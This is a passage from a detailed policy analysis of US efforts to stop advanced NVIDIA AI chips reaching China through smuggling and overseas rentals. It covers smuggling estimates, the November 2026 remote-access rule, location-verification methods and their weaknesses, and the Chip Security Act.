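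Procurement records are easier to obtain because many Chinese public institutions publish notices when they buy equipment, often with the model, the price and the winning supplier. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, November 2026) reported that universities on an American blacklist had obtained NVIDIA chips through such purchases. The finding matters because these are the users Washington most wants to exclude. A supplier may need a licence to sell a university on the Entity List even chips well below the usual performance limits.

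A procurement notice shows that a university chose a supplier, but not that the goods arrived. The supplier is usually a Chinese reseller, and the notice does not name the reseller's own source. When Reuters found similar tenders in 2024, it could not rule out that the sellers were using stock they had imported before the controls tightened. That explanation becomes less likely each year, and it cannot apply to chips that NVIDIA released after the ban. For older models, an investigator would need the serial number or import date to tell smuggled chips from leftover stock.

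### Estimating the total

Prosecutions show only the minimum amount of smuggling, because they cover only schemes that someone noticed, left enough evidence for a charge, and fell within reach of American courts. If a Malaysian reseller sells servers to a Chinese buyer and nobody in the United States takes part, American prosecutors may never hear of it. Seizures give an even lower minimum, because agents usually learn of a scheme after most of the goods are gone.

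Estimating the total from this minimum requires knowing what share of smuggling the authorities detect. The $974 million in Dennis's four cases would imply a total of about $1.9 billion if prosecutors had found half of all smuggling, or $9.7 billion if they had found a tenth. Nobody knows the share, and it has probably changed over time. More prosecutions in a year could mean that smuggling grew or that BIS and the FBI became better at finding it.

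The $974 million minimum may be slightly too high, because some charges may fail and the Houston figure includes attempted exports. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, cites press reports that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each carried out transactions worth more than $100 million. That gives a second minimum of $800 million, but the two cannot simply be added, because prosecutors may have charged members of the same networks.

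The best-known estimate of the total number of chips smuggled comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They inferred the total from the visible part of the trade, so the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling they assumed had gone unnoticed. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, and this uncertainty is the most informative part of the estimate.

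Later cases suggest that the bottom of that range is too low a guide to 2025. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, those servers would contain about 13,000 chips, more than the lowest estimate for all of 2024.

At the same price, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports would come to about 115,000 chips. That is close to the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, though Megaspeed's purchases were spread over more than two years. Any estimate of total smuggling therefore depends heavily on whether most of those chips are still in Southeast Asian data centres. If they are, one of the main reasons for suspecting very large diversion through the region no longer holds.

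Chip counts also understate the computing power gained when smugglers switch to newer models. Measured by TPP, 100,000 smuggled B200s would add as much computing power as about 227,000 H200s. By May 2026, BIS had approved more than 879,000 chips for legal sale to China, over six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If those sales had gone ahead in full, smuggled H200s would have mattered much less, and the main concern would have been smuggled Blackwell chips, which BIS does not approve for China.

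A better method would be to subtract the chips that inspectors can locate from the number sold. NVIDIA and the server makers know roughly how many advanced chips they have sold to customers in Southeast Asia. If inspectors confirmed 80 per cent of those chips by serial number, the other 20 per cent would be an upper limit on diversion from those sales. The real figure would be lower, because some missing chips would be broken, in storage or lawfully resold. No public count of this kind exists for the region.

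### Rewards for informants

Someone who works for a smuggler, a freight company or a careless seller may know about diversion long before BIS does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to report it. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026.

The bill would require BIS to set up a secure public website for reports. An informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also guarantee informants confidentiality and protect them from retaliation. The fines would pay for the rewards and for running the programme, so Congress would not need to provide new money. Warner and Rounds modelled the bill on a scheme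 at the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

Under the bill, an informant would receive between $25 million and $76 million from a fine as large as the $252 million that Applied Materials paid in February 2026. But the informant would get nothing unless BIS could collect the fine. Hao Global had almost no assets, and a reseller in Malaysia or Shenzhen may never pay an American penalty. The bill would therefore reward an employee of a large chipmaker or server company much more reliably than a clerk at a shell company, although the clerk may be the one who knows where the chips went.

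More reports would also mean more work for BIS, which already struggles to close its end-use checks on time. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed to pass the House and get the president's signature. In early December 2026 Congress was considering tighter export controls more broadly, and Hanson reported that some proposals could be added to the year-end defence bill.

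## Chips rented outside China

A company in Beijing can use advanced chips without smuggling them into China by renting them in Malaysia over the internet. The company uploads its data, trains a model on the NVIDIA hardware there, and downloads the result. Companies such as Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the computing power to Chinese technology groups, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. American export law did not restrict most of this remote access until November 2026.

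### Why the rules on goods missed renting

The EAR govern the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip receives the results of its calculations but none of these items. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). GPUs were not yet the standard hardware for AI in 2009.

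The headquarters test of November 2023 did not close the gap, because it depends on who the chips are for. If a Singaporean cloud company bought 1,000 H200s and rented them all to a Chinese company's subsidiary, the seller could argue that it needed no licence because the buyer was not Chinese. BIS warned in May 2025 that a licence could be necessary if the seller knew a cloud provider would train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programmes, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

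### The guidance of May 2026

On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed the chips that Chinese companies buy for their own data centres abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had incorporated the headquarters test for the most powerful chips, so once BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the test had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test still applied because it was older than the rule.

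Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) treats BIS's confirmation as the end of an ambiguity. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes an opening that the Trump administration had left for a year, and notes that it is unclear how many chips companies exported in that time. The difference affects liability, because on BIS's reading a company that supplied a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary without a licence in late 2025 broke the law, even if it had misread the rules in good faith. BIS also referred readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, through which companies report their own violations.

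BIS did not try to undo those sales or restrict renting. It told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing the chips they had.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the renting of chips abroad in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule added § 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, and this section requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are based in Macau or a D:5 country (a group that includes China), or have an ultimate parent there. Computing power is significant if its total processing performance (TPP) adds up to more than 12,000,000. Indirect access also counts, so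 a licence is still required if the Chinese customer rents through a reseller.

The rule regulates the supply of a chip for a particular use and does not treat renting as an export. The EAR already treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer that can need a licence. If a data centre in Japan bought 2,000 H200s to serve local banks and a year later rented half of them to a Chinese AI developer, it would then need a licence itself, even if it had played no part in the original export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

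Data centres in the United States appear to fall outside § 744.24, because nobody has exported their chips. A Chinese company could therefore lose access to 1,000 H200s in Tokyo but still rent the same number in Virginia.

Foreign manufacturers cannot avoid the control by building American chips into their own servers. The EAR often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, but Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers cannot rely on that exemption for these servers.

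BIS will review applications to rent chips case by case, but it still presumes that it will refuse a licence for a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore. This makes renting easier to license than owning. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat.

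The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip needs a licence when the chip's designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. This now applies to designers in Singapore and Malaysia as well as China, unless BIS has approved or authorised them.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that Chinese customers can rent from one data centre before its suppliers need a licence under § 744.24.

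| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 servers of eight |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 4.6 racks of 72 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.1 racks of 72 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (preliminary figures) | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 racks of 72 |

For current Blackwell chips, the threshold is therefore roughly four racks, which is a tiny part of a large data centre but still enough for serious work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800 to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The H800 has the same peak processing speed as the H200, so 757 H200s could repeat that training in about five months. The leading models of late 2026 take far more computing power, so the threshold will hinder their developers much more than it hinders companies training smaller models.

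TPP measures speed, not hours of use. A customer that rents 700 H200s for a year gets six times as much computing as one that rents 1,400 for a month, but only the one-month customer exceeds the threshold.

An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing its chips among "linked data centers", because BIS counts them together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents Chinese customers 400 H200s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore, BIS counts about 12.7 million TPP in total if the sites are linked, or about 6.3 million at each site if they are not. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

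A Chinese developer can apparently still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model across all ten sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Running a finished model for the public is much easier to split up, since each site can answer different users.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Even an operator that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS takes too long to review the application. NVIDIA says the review of its H200 sales took more than half a year.

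An operator that continues without a licence faces "future export restrictions". BIS cannot remove chips from a data centre in Thailand, but it can stop the operator from buying more. That should worry a growing cloud company much more than one that already has all the chips it needs.

### The licences for five countries

The destination licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil depends on where the chips are going, so it applies even if no Chinese company will use them. The exclusion for American companies and their subsidiaries depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exclusion covers only the destination licence, so an American cloud company that rents enough chips to Chinese customers is still subject to § 744.24.

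The table applies both requirements to chips that an exporter ships after 19 November.

| Data centre | H200s rented to Chinese customers | Licence because of use | Licence because of destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | 500 | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company, in Malaysia | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| American company, in Malaysia | 500 | No | No, but monthly reports |
| American company, in Malaysia | 1,000 | Yes | No, but monthly reports |
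| Japanese company, in Japan | 500 | No | No |
| Japanese company, in Japan | 1,000 | Yes | No |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence. It also makes an American headquarters more useful to smugglers. Hao Global, the shell company in the Houston case, was based in Texas. The monthly reports could help officials detect such smuggling, because they will show which American companies are suddenly sending large numbers of chips to Southeast Asia.

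### What a regulator would need to see

An inspector can confirm that every chip is in its rack without learning who uses the chips. To check compliance with § 744.24, BIS would need evidence held mostly by private companies outside the United States.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who holds it | What could hide the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the customer have a Chinese parent? | Ownership records, contracts, payments | Data centre, company registers, banks | A reseller or shell company in another country |
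| How much power does it receive? | Contracts, and logs of which chips each account used and when | Data centre | Several accounts under different names |
| Are two sites linked? | Network plans, workload-management software, traffic between sites | Operator and telecoms carriers | Connections that the operator adds after an inspection |
| Is the work a recommender system? | The software and records of each job | Mainly the customer | Training jobs under a false label |

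BIS requires data centres, chip factories abroad and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The data centre can do this best, since it knows who pays and how many chips each account uses. NVIDIA or a server maker must judge at the time of sale what a cloud company will later do with its capacity. As with other exports, the supplier's liability depends largely on what it knew, so each extra company between the supplier and the user makes a violation harder to prove.

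A Chinese AI developer could pay a Singaporean reseller to rent 1,000 H200s in Japan, and the data centre's operator would see a customer in Singapore. The operator has good reason to ask whom the reseller serves if it has three employees and spends millions of dollars a month on computing power, but may notice nothing odd if the developer is hidden among hundreds of genuine customers. Login addresses are weak evidence of a user's location, because someone in Beijing can route their connection through another country.

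Usage logs would show how many chips an account used at once, which is what the threshold is based on, but not necessarily what the chips were doing. Many operators rent out whole servers and let customers run their own software, and customers have commercial reasons to keep their code and data private. The recommender exemption is therefore harder to check than the threshold. For example, a social media company could use the same rented chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

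BIS also has to obtain the logs. A data centre operator that wants a licence has a reason to hand them over, but one that says its Chinese customers stay below 12,000,000 TPP may never apply. BIS would need a tip-off, the host government's help or an end-use check to verify this.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. If 1,000 H200s in Shanghai could help train a model for cyber-espionage or weapons design, the same chips could do so from Malaysia. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said the rule closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

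The argument for restricting rentals is strong if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, but weaker if Chinese customers would otherwise use smuggled chips, because an operator can cut off a tenant in minutes and nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Case-by-case review lets BIS keep some of that control by licensing rentals on condition that the operator shares its records.

BIS published the 132-page rule without first inviting comments, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, by which time the rule will have been in force for two months. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for industry. The firm also says that several of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers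 remotely are "contestable". Operators had relied on the 2009 opinion, and an operator that now applies for a licence could be giving BIS evidence of what the agency regards as a past violation.

Before the rule appeared, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang lobbied Trump to keep export controls loose, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals. Chip rentals complicate that argument because the customers are often Chinese AI developers who compete with American ones.

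The rule also met resistance inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pressed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce, which has to enforce the rule, had stood in the way. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

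Singapore responded cautiously in public. Its trade and digital ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). The digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026).

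Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data-centre boom. On 18 November, CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that Singapore and the United States would follow up on ways to maintain Singapore's access to advanced American technology.

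## Technical means of verifying where chips are

BIS has too few officers to visit every data centre that holds advanced chips, so researchers have looked for ways to confirm a chip's location remotely. Their leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message over the internet. This method relies on security features that recent AI chips already have.

### How response time limits distance

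A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a cryptographic key that only it holds and returns the result. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot reuse an old answer.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

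maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the message travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to at most 150 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light takes 17.3 milliseconds to cover the 5,200 km round trip. A chip that responds to a Singapore server in under 17 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. If it responds in 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 km of Singapore, which rules out all of mainland China.

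Real replies take longer than the formula assumes, because light moves through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip that really is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might take 5 milliseconds to answer. That would show only that it was within 750 km of the server, but this is enough to establish that the chip is not in China.

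Servers in several cities can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still rates the precision of this kind of tracking as relatively low. How much that matters depends on geography. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to show that a chip was in Vietnam. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, recommends dense networks of servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

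### How an owner could cheat

A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen can delay the chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther from Singapore. A relay in Singapore would not help, because the challenge would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. But an honest operator with a slow connection looks the same as a smuggler. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from either city, so the server has to treat the location as unconfirmed and try again.

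Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could also shorten the delay by using private high-speed cables. This works only if the system estimates distance from normal internet speeds. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, the link between delay and distance varies with routing and congestion. For example, a round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore might normally take 40 milliseconds, which the system would read as 2,600 km. A private line that cut the time to 26 milliseconds would make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be about 1,700 km from Singapore. Under the speed-of-light formula, 26 milliseconds allows for up to 3,900 km, so Shenzhen would remain a possibility. Fast cables cannot defeat this stricter formula, but it confirms fewer locations.

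An attacker who took over a landmark server could report false times. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a protocol that still works if an attacker controls a limited number of the servers.

The method depends most on keeping the key secret. A smuggler who copied the key out of a chip could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to sign the challenges while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that NVIDIA did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Such an attacker might extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser-scanning microscope. Each chip has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip, which would probably deter a small reseller more than a government laboratory.

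### Tests on real chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary version of the response-time method for NVIDIA's H100. The prototype shows that the chip can answer the method's challenges, but not that the system would withstand a determined smuggler with years to attack it.

Tee and Happel tested a way to identify a chip without a stored key, using the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. Their program makes the many processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs slightly from one GPU to the next. The manufacturer would record each chip's pattern before sale. A server would later make the chip repeat the race and send it a new "seed", a number that changes the race, so that the owner could not reuse an old result.

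Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time when they compared a single new run with the recorded ones, and every time when they used the better match of two new runs. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling hundreds of thousands apart. They also say they still need to test whether the patterns stay the same as chips age, travel and change temperature.

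Timing is a bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the server would have to subtract that computing time almost perfectly to learn anything about distance. An owner who made the program run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through a direct fibre. Fingerprinting could help confirm which chip is responding, but it would have to become much faster or more predictable before it could replace the key in a location check.

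### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore reveals little during shipping and storage, which is when brokers in the American smuggling cases sent servers on to China. If a server never starts up in Malaysia, the only clue is the lack of a reply.

A chip may also stop responding for an innocent reason, such as a fault. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. A dishonest operator could sell a few hundred working chips and report them as broken, unless it had to hand over the broken chips.

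A location check also cannot identify a chip's user, so chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia would pass.

### Inspections, satellites and seals

| Method | Main costs | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Stolen keys; chips that are switched off |
| On-site inspection | Staff, travel and access to the site | Staged equipment; a visit covers only one day |
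| Video inspection | Secure cameras and an auditor's time | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Recall of randomly chosen chips | Storage and trained staff at embassies | Replicas; chips that a smuggler brings back in time |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and an antenna with a view of the sky | Poor reception indoors; false signals |
| Tamper-evident seals and enclosures | Fitting them and checking them later | They reveal interference, not location |

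Avellar and Grunewald cite earlier research for the response-time figures. Even the highest annual cost, $12.5 million, equals only about 14 minutes of NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, so cost is a weak reason not to build the system.

During a visit, an inspector can open servers and question staff, but a well-prepared host can still deceive the inspector. The bogus servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet and confirm that the equipment runs. They also suggest using a working chip's key to verify its identity, a test that an empty case with a convincing sticker would fail. Combining inspections with cryptographic checks is therefore stronger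 than using either alone.

Inspecting a data centre by video costs less than travelling to it. An auditor can direct a staff member around the site, choose which racks to open, and ask for something unexpected, such as holding up a code, to show the footage is live. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material. But the IAEA's early system concentrated on inspecting declared facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Chip inspectors could likewise miss chips held elsewhere if they checked only the data centres that companies told them about.

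Another option is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald draw on earlier work by Grunewald and Tim Fist, who also produced the Center for a New American Security's smuggling estimate. They argue that a short deadline helps show that the chip was already in the country. However, a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who could get a few chips through customs could meet a 48-hour deadline. The method would work better against someone who had moved thousands of chips and could not predict which ones BIS would request, or who had sold them and could not get them back.

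Unlike phones, AI chips have no receiver for satellite positioning, and the signals are too weak to pass reliably through the walls and metal racks of a data centre. An operator could run a cable to an antenna on the roof, but whoever controls the cable can feed a false signal through it. Satellite trackers are better suited to crates in transit, when the chips inside cannot respond to a server.

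A seal shows whether someone has opened a server, if an inspector later looks at it, but a smuggler could ship the server to China with the seal intact. Enclosures are more useful for protecting the parts that a location check relies on, such as the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* discusses a more ambitious version called FlexHEG, which includes a secure processor to enforce rules on how people use a chip. Adding location checks to such a device would probably take less than a year. But if it could reliably block forbidden uses, regulators would have less need to know where the chip was.

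### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA had privately demonstrated its own version of the response-time method by December 2025. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report published in The Standard, describes a software update that uses the chips' security features and measures the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official said it would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. NVIDIA announced the software as an optional tool to help customers keep their equipment running.

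The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. The operator installs a small program on each server that reports temperature, power use, faults and other data to NVIDIA. NVIDIA says the program can read this data but cannot change the server's settings, and has published the source code so that customers can see what it collects. NVIDIA has also said that the software cannot disable a chip.

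Fleet Intelligence can check that a chip is genuine through attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own condition. NVIDIA's service compares the report with expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. An operator could alter the agent to send false temperatures but could not forge a signed report without the chip's key.

The software supports attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but cannot check their identity in the same way. Hopper chips were involved in several of the American smuggling cases, and the H200 is the main NVIDIA chip that BIS has licensed for China. The H100 prototype suggests that some form of location check is possible on older chips. But security features are harder to add after a sale, because an owner might reinstall old firmware that lacks them.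 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* found that the H100 appears to have some protection against this, but judged it probably too weak.

On 30 November 2026, days before Jensen Huang testified to Congress, NVIDIA made the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. The aim was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion", according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. NVIDIA also announced a team for national security and global intelligence. A new head of compliance will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring programme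 to qualify as official NVIDIA partners.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. That is a substantial trial, but Megaspeed alone may have bought about as many chips, judging by the value of its imports. Nvidia's new tracking requirement should increase coverage.

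NVIDIA's main sanction against a company that will not install the software is to refuse to sell it more chips or to withdraw its partner status, but a smuggler who already has enough chips has little to lose. The reports also go to NVIDIA rather than to BIS. Fleet Intelligence could expose a customer like Megaspeed sooner, but officials would learn of it only if NVIDIA told them or the law required a report.

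### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would create such a duty to report. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. The original text (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to require "location verification" on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026.

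The committee's version is less specific about technology. It calls for a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The commerce secretary could choose a response-time check, but the bill also allows other methods, such as periodic inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations as an allowed method. If Commerce accepted a signed statement from the owner, the law would add little to the certifications that BIS already collects. Two administrations could therefore apply the same text with very different levels of checking.

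The amended version also allows more time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two texts. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but quotes the main passages of the committee's version.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering to BIS | Within 180 days | Within one year |
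| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Use of those stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them if appropriate | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026 on these terms, exporters might not need the first mechanisms until December 2027, and stronger ones could take until the end of 2030. These are maximum periods, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give an operator time to move equipment before a visit. The committee's version would allow but not require Commerce to keep a register of each exported chip's location and user. Without a register, BIS would struggle to tell a missing chip from one it never expected to find at a site.

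The requirement would apply when a company exports or reexports a chip, or transfers one within a foreign country. It would not by itself cover a chip that is already in a Malaysian data centre and stays there. The bill also prohibits Commerce from requiring a kill switch, a feature for disabling a chip remotely, so a location check may reveal a smuggled chip without stopping it from working.

### From committee to the defence bill

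Supporters tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to add the Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, calling the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In mid-November, the three measures were still only candidates for inclusion in the Senate's version.

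Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He led the hearing with Huang the same day and opened it by saying that "our national security was jeopardized". His approval allowed lawmakers to add the measures to the package.

By 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The bill also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which is intended to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, another export control measure. The previous year, NVIDIA had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support,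 to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill. This time, bipartisan criticism of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped supporters of the new measures.

### Objections from NVIDIA and the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, recalled NVIDIA's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

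Foster's account is second-hand, but NVIDIA's own product supports it. NVIDIA requires overseas customers to run software that checks location by response time, so it can hardly maintain that the basic method is impossible. It is fairer to call the method untested. The public evidence consists of a rudimentary prototype, a fingerprinting experiment on 24 chips and NVIDIA's description of its own system, none of which shows how often a well-funded smuggler could defeat the checks.

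NVIDIA has also argued that backdoors and kill switches would give hackers a way into its chips and damage trust in American technology. China's government has separately questioned the company about possible backdoors. The Act's supporters can point to the ban on mandated kill switches, and to the difference between a chip that responds to a location check and one that can be shut down remotely. Even with the ban, a flaw in the location software could expose a customer's system. Publishing the code, as NVIDIA has done with its agent, lets outsiders look for such flaws.

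FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, backs the Act, arguing that it would make export controls more effective and advanced chips harder for China to obtain. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that verification in general can be worthwhile even if smugglers sometimes evade it, as long as it raises their costs. A smuggler who now needs a false customer and a freight company would also have to steal a key from each chip or explain why thousands of chips had stopped responding. That would not stop every scheme, but it would give BIS a reason to visit a particular data centre while the evidence was still recent.

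## China's own controls on chips and rare earths

Beijing has already cited Congress's push for tracking features in exported chips as grounds for objecting to one. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed for China to meet earlier American limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, as well as claims that NVIDIA could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence with the summons. NVIDIA replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches.

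Washington had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and told NVIDIA in mid-July that it would license them again. After the summons, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. By late August a few Chinese customers had American licences, but NVIDIA had recorded no H20 revenue from China for the quarter, according to Fortune (2025). H20 sales in the following quarter were about $50 million, less than a thousandth of the company's revenue. Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's finance chief, said in the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders never came, and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

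### From a ban to small quotas

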